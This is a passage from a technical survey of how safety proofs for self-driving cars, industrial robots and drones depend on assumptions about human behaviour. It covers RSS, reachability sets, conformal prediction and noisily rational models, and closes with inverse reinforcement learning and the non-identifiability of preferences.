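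They therefore aim for a narrower guarantee, that the car will never cause an accident. To define "cause", they turn the legal duty of care into five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can without causing another. The car is responsible for a collision if it broke the formal version of these rules. The last rule makes the guarantee more than a way to avoid blame, because a car that detects another driver misbehaving must take evasive action if it can do so safely.

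Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone follows the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), there are no collisions, an outcome they call "utopia". Hasuo reads this as assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each car may rely on the others to behave responsibly because it has to do so itself, much as in the contracts that Phan-Minh and colleagues proposed. Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect RSS to end accidents, and values it partly because it makes clear who is liable. Manufacturers benefit from that clarity, which is one reason for others to look closely at how RSS assigns liability.

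Several of the cases left uncovered involve ordinary mistakes:

- A pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light. The car has a green light and may drive at normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible.
- A parked car may hide a child. The self-driving car may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly enter its path.
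- A car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the self-driving car behind it hits that vehicle. The self-driving car was allowed to assume that the car ahead was keeping its own safe distance. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the crash, so nobody is clearly responsible.

The argument that absolute safety is impossible justifies excluding some cases from the guarantee, but not necessarily these ones. A car could pass parked vehicles slowly enough to stop for a child who runs out, though the trip would take longer, whereas no speed would protect it from a lorry that swerves into its side.

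Early data from Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, suggest how much the narrower guarantee leaves out. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports every contact over 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained operator at the wheel. There were 18 actual contacts and 29 that occurred only in simulations of what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. Nearly all of the 47, including the eight most severe, involved a broken traffic rule or another error by someone else. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of Waymo's.

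Waymo assessed its own cars, and the simulated contacts depend on its models of how people react. But rear-end collisions are easy to classify, and under RSS the rear driver is normally responsible for them. A fleet could therefore fully satisfy "not the cause" and still have most of these collisions. Passengers would reasonably want to know both how many collisions a fleet causes and how many it has in total.

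### Assuming that others obey the law

RSS needs a separate definition of a dangerous situation for each type of road. A more general method computes every place another road user could reach and keeps the car out of all of them. The reachable set at time t contains every state that a person can be in at t, given where they might be now and what their bounds allow. For someone moving along a line from position p at speed v, with acceleration of at most A in either direction, it is the interval

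p + vt ± ½At².

The uncertainty in a car's position grows with the square of time. If A is 8 m/s² and nothing else limits the car, its position is uncertain by 4 m in each direction after one second and by 36 m after three. The sets of possible positions would soon cover a busy road.

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, keep the reachable sets manageable by assuming that other drivers do not reverse in their lane, accelerate beyond a given speed, or move into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. They also avoid looking far ahead. In each planning cycle, the system takes the first part of the planner's intended route and adds a fallback action, such as braking or moving to the hard shoulder. It then checks that the combined path stays clear of every reachable set. The car proceeds if the check succeeds and otherwise carries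 out the fallback action from the previous cycle, which has already passed the check. As in the RSS proof, the car moves only from one safe situation to the next.

The planner does not need to be reliable, because the car checks every proposed manoeuvre before carrying it out. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested a version of this method on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car carried out only safe manoeuvres, even when its planner had no information about other road users. Pek and colleagues call the guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules.

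*SanDRA* (2025) applies the same idea to a car in which a large language model makes the driving decisions. Its guarantee likewise covers all behaviour by others that fits the assumed traffic rules and modelling assumptions. A language model's proposals are harder to predict than a conventional planner's, but the proof requires no extra assumptions about people.

When someone breaks a rule, the framework of Pek, Koschi and Althoff drops the assumption that this person obeys it and computes a larger set of possible movements for them alone. In one example, a pedestrian suddenly crosses on a red light as the car approaches at 13.8 m/s, and the car avoids a collision by carrying out its fallback action. This improves on a fixed assumption because the car no longer relies on a driver to stay in the correct lane after that driver has left it.

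The method can react only after it detects a violation, so dropping the assumption of lawful behaviour helps most when people break the rules early and visibly. Until then, the fallback action has been checked only against lawful behaviour. If an oncoming car crosses the centre line when it is 10 m away, the system will compute a larger set of possible positions for the car in a few milliseconds, but every remaining path may intersect that set.

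### Assuming only an evasive action

*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a person may do almost anything in normal driving but will try to avoid a crash when one threatens. The designer specifies a robot backup action, such as gentle braking, which the person is expected to anticipate, and a set of human backup actions. The paper assumes that the person will take some action from this set when they cannot otherwise be sure of staying safe, but the robot does not have to know which. In the experiments, the set contained every combination of braking at between half and all of the robot's backup rate and steering by up to 18 degrees to either side.

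A program called a shield checks each move the robot's controller proposes. It computes every state that could follow if the robot made the move and then kept braking while the person took any of the backup actions. If all these futures end with both cars stopped and no collision, the shield allows the move. Otherwise the robot brakes. At a junction, the robot may therefore go first if the other driver would only need to brake slightly to avoid a collision, and it gives way if not.

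A backup action requires less than full compliance with traffic rules, since the person may speed or change lanes without warning as long as they brake when it matters. But it does require the driver to notice the danger and respond to it, which RSS does not. RSS bounds what the front driver's car can do, and a sleeping driver satisfies that bound.

The researchers tested the shield on merging, crossing and turning left across traffic. With simulated people, the shielded robot was safe in every run and almost as fast as an aggressive controller that ignored people and often hit them. The researchers then asked 18 real people to steer the other car with a keyboard, putting safety first but also trying to reach their goal before the robot. With these participants, the shielded robot had some unsafe runs, and a hand-built controller with no guarantee was somewhat safer but much slower.

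The theorem still held. In a simulation the designers know exactly how the cars move, so unless the software had a bug, the person in each unsafe run must not have acted as assumed. Inala and colleagues had chosen the backup actions to make the robot as aggressive as possible while keeping the simulated people safe, and real people were slower, clumsier or bolder than the simulated ones. The researchers suggest more conservative settings based on data from real drivers. They also say that the designer is responsible for choosing assumptions that reasonable drivers satisfy, and that "fault" in "safety modulo fault", the name of their guarantee, does not mean the driver is to blame.

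### Where the numbers come from

All of these proofs need values for their bounds, and part of the process for setting them is standardised. In April 2022, a working group of the engineering organisation IEEE on the behaviour of automated driving systems published IEEE 2846, which lists the aspects of other people's behaviour that a safety model has to make assumptions about in a set of common scenarios. According to *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023), driving behind another vehicle requires one bound, on how hard that vehicle may brake. A pedestrian walking across the road away from a crossing requires nine, on speed, acceleration, braking, turning and drifting sideways.

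The bounds should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. IEEE 3321-2024, a companion document published in April 2025, describes ways to choose the values for a given place and situation and to check them against performance targets. IEEE 2846a-2025 amends the standard itself. All three documents state that following them does not guarantee the safety of the overall system, and the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction. Developers who follow the standard are less likely to forget an assumption, but they can still choose a poor value for one.

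Certad and colleagues tried to obtain values from recordings. A drone had filmed a university campus in Aachen for almost three hours on weekdays, capturing 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. For each scenario, the researchers took the largest value they observed as the bound. Some of the results are:

| Bound | Largest value observed | Cases |
|---|---|---|
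| Braking by a vehicle ahead | 2.01 m/s² | 328 |
| Braking by a cyclist ahead | 2.46 m/s² | 132 |
| Braking by a pedestrian ahead | 0.95 m/s² | 3 |
| Acceleration of a pedestrian crossing the road | 6.45 m/s² | 1,464 |
| Speed of a pedestrian crossing the road | 8.24 m/s | 1,464 |

A safety proof requires a limit on future behaviour, and the maximum in a sample may not be one. If the cases are independent and come from the same conditions as future ones, the chance that the next case exceeds the largest of the n so far is 1/(n + 1). For vehicle braking this is about 1 in 330, which is high enough to matter given how often a car follows another in a week. For pedestrians walking ahead of a car it is 1 in 4, and Certad and colleagues warn that this bound may not be representative. With 95% confidence, one can claim only that fewer than 0.9% of future cases will exceed the vehicle bound and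 fewer than 63% will exceed the pedestrian bound. Even these figures are optimistic, because one road user can appear in several cases.

The sample also contains few emergencies, if any. At the campus speed limit of 50 km/h, a car needs 48 m to stop if it brakes at the observed maximum of 2.01 m/s², but 12 m if it brakes at 8 m/s². A following car that relied on the observed maximum could expect the car ahead to travel 36 m further than it does in an emergency stop. Knowledge of tyres and brakes is a better basis for this bound than three hours of data from quiet traffic.

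The pedestrian acceleration, by contrast, looks too high. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.09 m/s² for the sprinter Usain Bolt, less than half the maximum recorded on the Aachen campus. The most likely explanation is an error in the video tracking. Maximums are especially sensitive to such errors because a single bad frame can determine them.

Researchers therefore disagree widely about how a pedestrian can move. Pek, Koschi and Althoff limit pedestrian acceleration to 0.6 m/s² in their examples, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use 2 m/s² in theirs. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s could move up to 1.7 m in the next second under the first limit, 2.4 m under the second and 4.6 m under the Aachen value. A car that passes a pedestrian with 2 m to spare is provably safe under the first assumption but not under the other two.

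### How often drivers exceed the bounds

Tyre grip limits how hard nearly all drivers can brake, but some proofs also assume that people drive lawfully or responsibly, and that assumption can be checked against data from large numbers of ordinary drivers. In *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development*, Beale and Ali (2025) analysed 34 million miles that about 3,400 Americans drove in instrumented cars between 2010 and 2013. On roads with a 65 mph limit, drivers aged 16 to 19 drove about half their miles at 5 to 15 mph above the limit.

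This matters when a car assumes a maximum speed for traffic it cannot see, as a car may in RSS when it pulls out from behind a building. If a designer sets that maximum to the legal limit, the assumption will often be false on roads like these. Setting it 15 mph higher would make the assumption true far more often, but the car would have to edge out more slowly or wait for a better view.

Beale and Ali also measured headway, the time a car takes to cover the gap to the vehicle ahead. If two cars travel at the same speed, and the rear driver reacts after one second and then brakes exactly as hard as the front car, the RSS formula without the extra acceleration requires a headway of one second. With any less, the cars collide if the front car makes an emergency stop. On the 65 mph roads, the youngest drivers drove about 25% of their miles behind another vehicle with a headway of less than one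 second, and drivers aged 65 to 69 drove about 11%.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) checked recorded traffic against a safe-distance rule that assumed a reaction time of one second. Drivers in the German recordings lacked a safe distance about 8% of the time. In both German and Chinese traffic, about a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind. An earlier analysis had found far fewer violations, mainly because it did not include the reaction time.

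*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) covers more than 14 million data points from Waymo's public recordings. Just over half of the drivers kept the safe distance strictly. Most of the others deviated only slightly, and some of the worst apparent violations were detection errors that showed two vehicles overlapping.

These figures measure different things, and each depends on parameters the researchers chose, but they all show that following too closely is common. This does not affect the basic RSS theorem, which needs only a limit on the front car's braking. It does weaken the swerving example, where the self-driving car relies on the driver ahead to keep a safe distance from traffic the car cannot see, because a large minority of drivers do not keep one. Close following also explains why so many of Waymo's contacts came from behind.

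### People beside robots

Fewer people share space with a factory robot than with a car, and those people move more slowly, so the robot's designers can use simpler bounds. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards such as light curtains around machinery, assumes that a person walks at up to 1.6 m/s and reaches at up to 2.0 m/s. The distance between the safeguard and the machine must be at least the assumed speed multiplied by the time the machine needs to stop, plus an allowance for how far someone can reach before the sensor detects them.

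The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, includes rules for robots that work without a fence, measure the distance to a person and stop before it becomes too small. The calculation has the same structure as the RSS following distance. In an invented example, a robot arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s, reacts within 0.1 seconds, and then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m in that time and the robot covers 0.25 m, so the two must start at least 0.89 m apart, before any allowance for reach and measurement error. If the person jogs at 3 m/s, 0.89 m is too short by 0.56 m.

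The standard speeds are conventions for how fast people move at work, not limits of the human body. Employers can make them more accurate by forbidding running near the robot, a rule road authorities cannot impose on pedestrians. Even then, someone who trips towards the robot may exceed the standard speeds.

Keeping a robot almost a metre away from every worker would rule out most close collaboration. A more detailed method predicts where each part of a worker's arm can be. Cameras measure the positions and velocities of the shoulder, elbow and wrist. If a joint is at position p with velocity v and its acceleration never exceeds A, after time t it lies within a ball of radius ½At² around p + vt. A speed limit V gives a second ball, of radius Vt around p. The wrist also cannot be further from the shoulder than the arm is long, which gives a third ball. If all three assumptions are true, the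 wrist is inside all three balls, and the robot needs to avoid only their overlap. Joining the regions for neighbouring joints, with a margin for the thickness of the arm, gives a set that contains the whole arm.

The acceleration bound is tighter than the speed bound only over short times. With illustrative values of 20 m/s² for A and 2 m/s for V, the acceleration ball has a radius of 0.1 m after 0.1 seconds, and the speed ball has a radius of 0.2 m. After 0.3 seconds, the radii are 0.9 m and 0.6 m. Measuring velocity therefore helps a lot if the robot can stop quickly, but little if it stops slowly.

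Researchers can test such sets directly against motion recordings. They compute the set for a later moment from one frame of a recording, then check whether the person is inside it at that moment. The test covers only the recorded movements, so a recording of someone calmly assembling parts does not show whether the set would contain the same person snatching a hand away from something hot.

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of test to pedestrians at a large junction in Tianjin. It computes the reachable sets from earlier recordings instead of fixed bounds, and shrinks them by grouping the recordings according to what the pedestrian was doing, such as crossing to the right or crossing straight ahead. For a pedestrian on one corner, the set for crossing to the right covered about 140 square metres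 on average, compared with about 650 without the grouping. Some cars could continue through the junction with the smaller set, whereas the larger one would have blocked it completely.

They also proved that the set always contains the pedestrian's true position if the system identifies the behaviour correctly and the earlier recordings include the full range of movements. On about 100 seconds of new recordings, the smaller sets contained the true position about 91% of the time for predictions more than three seconds ahead. The larger sets did so about 98% of the time for predictions more than six seconds ahead. The larger sets do not depend on identifying the behaviour, so at least some of the misses happened because pedestrians moved in ways that the earlier recordings or the simple model of motion did not cover.

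Söderlund and colleagues regard this accuracy as satisfactory and expect better identification to improve it. It may well be enough for planning a comfortable route, but it is poor evidence for the theorem's condition, because the pedestrian was outside the set about one time in eleven and the set is supposed to contain every possible position. Predictions that give each movement a probability, as the noisily rational model does, at least include such misses in the calculation.

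## Predicting noisy choices in traffic and around robots

A worst-case set is useful only if it leaves the robot somewhere to go, and in a crowd it may not. If people can walk in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s and a robot plans two seconds ahead, each person could be anywhere in a circle of about 32 m². With one person for every 5 m² of floor, scattered at random, the circles leave less than 0.2% of the floor free.

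Roboticists call the result the freezing robot problem. The planner judges every way forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) points out that performance suffers before a robot freezes. It cites one experiment in which performance was three times worse at 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not freeze until the density reached 0.55. Many designers therefore try to keep the probability of a collision low rather than claim that one is impossible. This requires a model of how likely people are to make each movement.

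### The noisily rational model

The usual choice in robotics is the noisily rational model, in which people tend to pick better options but sometimes pick worse ones. The probability that a person takes action u is

P(u) = exp(β·Q(u)) / Σ exp(β·Q(u′)),

where Q(u) is the value of the action to the person and the sum runs over every action u′ they could take. The reliability parameter β is zero or more. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best action almost every time.

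Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use this formula to steer a small drone around someone walking through a room. They assume that the person wants to reach a known goal by the shortest route, so the value of a step is minus the total distance walked if the person takes it and then heads straight for the goal. Suppose the goal is 5 m ahead. A one-metre step forward gives a total of 5 m, and a one-metre step to the side gives 6.1 m. If these are the only two options, the formula gives:

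| Reliability β | Step forward | Step to the side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 49% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 0.002% (about 1 in 59,000) |

The predicted choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the difference in value, so a β estimated for distances in metres has no meaning for fines in dollars.

To get from these choices to a safety bound, Fisac and colleagues proceed as follows:

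1. They apply the formula step by step to obtain the probability of each position the person could occupy at each future moment.
2. They compute a worst-case bound on how far the drone can stray from its plan, for instance because of wind, and enlarge the no-go zone around the person by that amount.
3. For each moment in the plan, they add up the probabilities of all positions that would put the drone inside the zone. If the total exceeds 1%, the planner rejects that point.

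The proof still uses hard bounds for the drone, whose physics the designers know, and uses probabilities only for the person.

The 1% limit applies to each moment separately. If a plan has ten moments with a 1% risk each, the risk for the whole plan lies between 1%, if the same movements by the person cause all the dangers, and 10%, if different movements cause each one. Fisac and colleagues use the lower figure and acknowledge that it is optimistic. They argue that the drone replans constantly and can turn away before a collision. That is reasonable if there is still room to turn, but the 1% is then a rule for choosing plans, not a proven limit on collisions. To prove a limit on collisions for the whole plan, they would have to add up the ten risks.

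These probabilities also depend on the list of goals and the value function. Suppose the person is heading for a door off to the side, which is not on the list. With β at 10, the drone's model gives a sideways step a probability of 1 in 59,000, so the drone may plan a path right in front of the door. The calculated collision risk is correct for the modelled person, but the real risk could be high.

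### Lowering trust in the model

Fisac and colleagues respond to this misspecification by reinterpreting β as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person, and they estimate it from the person's movements using Bayes' rule. Suppose the drone initially assigns a 99% probability to β being 10 and a 1% probability to it being 0.05. The person then steps to the side. This step is almost impossible under the high value but ordinary under the low one, so the probability of the low value rises to 99.7%. The drone's predictions spread out and it keeps further away from the person. Older observations gradually lose weight, so trust in the model can recover once the person becomes predictable again.

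The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive method with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three methods did about equally well. When people had to walk around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer and took longer to reach their goal. When people walked to an unlisted goal, the three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. The recorded people could not react to the drone, and the researchers measured safety by how close the drone came to a person, not by collisions.

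A drone with permanently low trust came closer to people than the adaptive one, possibly because the model represents an unpredictable person as someone who wanders. A person who picks each one-metre step at random is typically about 3 m from the start after nine steps, but a person walking to an unlisted door covers 9 m. Even at β = 0, the model therefore underestimates how far a purposeful person can get. Frequent replanning reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

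*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) offers a compromise with the worst-case approach. It uses the probabilities only to discard actions below a threshold and treats all the others as equally possible at every step. With a threshold of 5%, the sideways step in the table is kept at β = 0.05 and β = 1 but discarded at β = 10. The predicted set may therefore miss a person's first unexpected step, but once trust has fallen, it includes a person who keeps walking to the side.

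Early versions of confidence-aware prediction were slow, so they were demonstrated only with slow robots and at most two people. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, simulate many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. Their method runs about 300 times faster than an equivalent method on an ordinary processor and updates its predictions 125 times a second. It estimates the person's goal and reliability together, so someone can be predictable on the way to one shelf in a shop and erratic on the way to another. They demonstrated it on a real robot moving among several people. One of their planners adds a large penalty wherever the probability of a collision reaches 10%, which is ten times the threshold Fisac and colleagues used. The penalty discourages the robot from taking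 such risks but does not strictly forbid it. Faster updates let the robot notice a deviation sooner, but the person's goal may still be missing from the list of goals the method considers.

### Choices the model cannot describe

Lowering β makes the modelled person's choices more random, but never makes them more likely to choose the worse of two options than the better one. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) studied situations in which most people choose the worse option. In one of them, a person and a robot arm stack cups into a tower. A stable tower always stands and earns 20 points. An unstable tower earns 105 points if it stands, but it collapses 80% of the time, so it is worth 21 points on average. Under the noisily rational model, the probability that a person chooses the stable tower is at most 50%, whatever the value of β. Yet most of the 50 people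 in an online survey chose it, and ten people who worked with the robot in a laboratory built it in 75% of trials.

Kwon and colleagues explain this with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both the sizes and the probabilities of rewards. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward of R points feels as if it were worth R^0.88. The stable tower then feels worth 14.0 and the unstable one 0.2 × 105^0.88, or 12.0, which reverses their order. When the robot used this risk-aware model, it reached less often for the cups that people wanted. The ten participants finished significantly faster, and the robot arm travelled a significantly shorter distance.

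Kwon and colleagues also asked 30 people to imagine driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light carried a $500 fine, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. Most chose to stop whether the light had a 95% or a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating was the better bet at 5%. The researchers scored the models by the logarithm of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between predicted and actual choices. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational one −3.3, where lower is better. The two models did about equally well at 95%, so the risk-aware model's advantage came from the 5% case.

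The risk-aware model has more parameters, and in the cup survey the researchers tested both models on the same choices they had used to fit them. This favours the more flexible model, so the laboratory trials are better evidence. The failure seems to be confined to choices between options of similar value. When one option in the driving survey was much better than the other, people chose it in 93% of trials. The surveyed drivers were too cautious, and a car that wrongly expects an oncoming driver to accelerate loses time by waiting. The opposite mistake could cause a crash, but Kwon and colleagues tested it only with simulated drivers.

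The noisily rational model can also mispredict choices because it counts similar options separately. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked 80 people online to choose a route around an obstacle on a map, and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group chose between a route on the left and an equally long one on the right, and 47.5% went left. The other group, of 37 people, had two additional routes on the right that closely resembled the first. The noisily rational model's prediction for the left fell to 23%, but 41% went left. Bobu and colleagues' own model, which gives less weight to routes that resemble each other, predicted 47.5%. With 37 people, a result of 41% is compatible with a true share of about 26% to 57%. That range is narrow enough to reject the standard prediction but too wide to confirm the new one precisely.

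The difference can matter for a safety threshold, because a designer can divide the space beside an obstacle into any number of nearly identical paths, and the number chosen changes the predicted risk but not the person's behaviour. If a model contains 100 equally good paths on the right and one on the left, the formula gives the left path a probability just under 1%. A robot with a 1% threshold could then drive through the left path, although people who see the choice as left or right would go there about half the time.

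### Calibrating on past errors

Conformal prediction avoids the question of how people make choices. It starts from any method of predicting movement, however crude, and measures how wrong the method has been. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the procedure for a car and a pedestrian:

1. Record N encounters. For each one, find the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions.
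2. Sort these N errors from smallest to largest. If α is the acceptable miss rate, take the error in place ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounding up, and call it r.
3. In the next encounter, keep the car clear of every point within r of the predicted path.

With 99 recordings and a miss rate of 10%, r is the 90th smallest error. If the next encounter is statistically like the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds r at most 10% of the time. The exact condition is exchangeability, which means shuffling the old and new encounters would not change their joint probability.

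A poor predictor produces a large r, but the guarantee still holds. However, it is an average over all encounters and may not hold for every kind of person. If 5% of pedestrians are children who run, a method with a 10% miss rate could miss every one of them.

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei et al., 2026) applies conformal prediction to people working beside a robot arm. The system estimates the positions of 13 joints from camera images and predicts them up to 0.4 seconds ahead, with a region around each joint calibrated to contain it 99.99% of the time. The median region has a volume of 0.090 m³. The standard assumption that a body part can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction gives a median of 0.686 m³, which is 7.6 times as large.

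To estimate how often a missed prediction would lead to dangerous contact, the researchers then placed the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot. With 99.999% confidence, they found that dangerous failures occur at a rate of at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Collaborative robots commonly aim for a safety level that requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ per hour. That level also has hardware and software requirements, which the system may not meet because it has no redundant channel.

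The bound is only as reliable as the test data are representative of a real workplace. The calibration data came from one person and the test data from another, and joints fell outside their regions in 0.016% of cases instead of the intended 0.01%. Thumm and colleagues removed test movements faster than 2 m/s because the standard assumes that none occur. This makes the comparison with the standard fair, but it leaves out sudden lunges. They also assumed that a person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. Their system includes a monitor for unfamiliar poses and movements, but in this test it removed only 2 of the 436 failed predictions. A factory would have to repeat the calibration with its own workers and tasks before relying on the bound.

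Other papers try to handle such differences while the robot is running or in advance. *CoCoNav* (2026), a system for robots in crowds, keeps adjusting its margins based on its recent prediction errors. If it cannot verify a plan, it tries fallback actions and then emergency braking. *When Environments Shift* (2026) enlarges the predicted regions so that the guarantee also covers environments that differ from the calibration data.

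### When people react to the robot

The robot's own behaviour can make the next encounter differ from the recorded ones. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that recordings of a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with a crossing in which the car accelerates. If the car uses the recordings to choose a smaller margin and drives more boldly, pedestrians respond to that change, and the recordings no longer describe them. New recordings lead to a different margin and way of driving, so the problem can recur.

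Fisac and colleagues assumed that people ignore the drone, and reasoned that anyone who avoids it only makes a collision less likely. But ignoring people's reactions makes robots freeze. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), even perfect predictions of each individual do not prevent freezing unless the planner also models how people and robots cooperate to avoid each other. A robot that relies on people to make room for it gets through the crowd, but its safety depends on how they respond.

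Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured the effect of reactions in simulations where each agent plans its own route around the others. With two agents and an allowed miss rate of 15%, a single calibration missed 0.3% of positions. The agent was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck, and it reached its goal without a collision in 90.5% of runs. With three agents and an allowed miss rate of 10%, the same method missed 40.4% of positions. A designer therefore cannot assume that an outdated calibration will keep misses below the allowed rate.

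Their remedy is to drive with the new margin, record how the others respond, recalibrate, and repeat until the margin stops changing. When they also retrained the predictor each round, the miss rate with three agents fell to 7.1% and there were no collisions in the test runs. Without retraining, the miss rate was 11.0%, slightly above the target, and the margins started changing again when they continued the process. The guarantee applies only once the margin has stopped changing, so the early rounds would be risky if the other agents were people. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) avoids this risk by recalibrating on simulated people who react to the robot's latest plan. The result then depends on whether real people react as the simulated ones do.

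Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee in every round, including the early ones. Before the car changes its plan, they enlarge the margin by the most that the change could affect the pedestrian:

new margin ≥ r + K × (change in the car's plan),

where r comes from the latest recordings and K limits how strongly the pedestrian can react. Suppose r is 0.6 m and a change of 1 m/s in the car's speed can shift the pedestrian's path by at most 0.5 m. If the car plans to go 0.4 m/s faster, it needs a margin of 0.8 m. The first plan needs a margin that is already known to be safe, such as a very large one.

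In the simulation, a pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, and the predictor did not account for this reaction. The predicted region was supposed to contain the pedestrian's path in at least 90% of runs. With a single calibration, the share fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating without the extra term also missed the target in the early rounds, but the full method met it in every round. These failure rates are not collision rates, because a pedestrian who leaves the predicted region by backing away from the car is not necessarily in danger. In a second test with simulated drones, even the simpler methods avoided all collisions, because the other drones had also learned to avoid collisions and their behaviour changed little.

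K is a hard limit on human behaviour, much like a maximum braking rate, even though conformal prediction was supposed to work without a model of the person. It is also harder to justify than a braking limit, since no law of physics determines how far someone will jump when a car speeds up. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues let designers estimate K from data, but their theoretical guarantee uses a bound that holds for every possible change of plan. Their proof that the margin settles is more demanding still, because it requires a feedback gain of less than 1/3. This gain measures how strongly a change in the margin feeds back through people's reactions. They used a gain of 0.6 in the drone test, so the theorem does not explain why the margin settled there.

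Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, prove more general limits for predictors that influence what they predict. Their parameter L bounds how much the probability of any event can change for each unit of change in the predictor. They look for an equilibrium, where retraining the predictor on the behaviour it causes would no longer change it. If the deployed predictor is within ε of that equilibrium, coverage at equilibrium falls short of the target by at most Lε. With a 90% target, L = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that coverage is at least 85%.

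The guarantee needs roughly 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as it would without any reaction, which means four times as many recordings at L = 0.5 and a hundred times as many at L = 0.9. When L reaches 1, no amount of data is enough for a method that has to work in every such environment, unless its predicted region is allowed to contain everything. A robot using such a region would have to assume that a pedestrian could be anywhere, and it would freeze again. The theorem does not rule out success in a particular environment with strong reactions, but a designer would need to know more about those reactions than their maximum strength.

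## Learning what people want from imperfect demonstrations and judgements

The designers of a drone or a car can write down the harm they want to avoid, because everyone agrees on what a collision is. An equally clear definition for the deletion agent would have to list every piece of data that anyone in the company still wants, and nobody has that list. Designers therefore often let an agent learn what people want from their past choices or judgements. A proof can then show that the agent respects what it learned, but G₂ also requires that what it learned is correct.

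The standard method for learning goals from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL):

1. Describe the situations a person can face, the actions open to them, and how likely each action is to lead to each next situation.
2. Record how the person acts. Their policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation.
3. Choose a behavioural model f. A reward function R scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and f(R) is the policy that someone with those wishes would follow.
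4. Search for a reward function R′ for which f(R′) matches π.

The agent then acts to maximise R′. The safety proof holds only if R′ is close enough to the person's true reward function, R*. Some differences, such as doubling every reward, don't matter because they leave the best choices unchanged. Other differences come from the behavioural model in step 3, which is usually that people always choose the best action or that they are noisily rational.

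### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) asks what a learner can infer if it does not know in advance how rational the person is. The learner must infer the person's reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Any pair with p(R) = π, where π is the person's behaviour, explains that behaviour perfectly.

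Suppose the engineer always approves requests to delete test logs and old backups, and always refuses requests to delete customer records. Here are three explanations:

| Explanation | Wants gone | Wants to keep | How the engineer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Test logs, old backups | Customer records | Always does what they want |
| B | Test logs | Old backups, customer records | Does what they want, but approves anything labelled "old" without looking |
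| C | Customer records | Test logs, old backups | Always does the opposite of what they want |

All three predict the same approvals and refusals, but they imply different behaviour for the agent, which should clear out old backups under A and protect them under B. The company could test B by removing the word "old" from some labels. No such test can distinguish A from C, because C reverses both the goals and the choices, and the two reversals cancel out in every situation.

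Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and output the observed policy. Observation alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. Whatever the agent does, its shortfall from the best policy under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy under any reward function.

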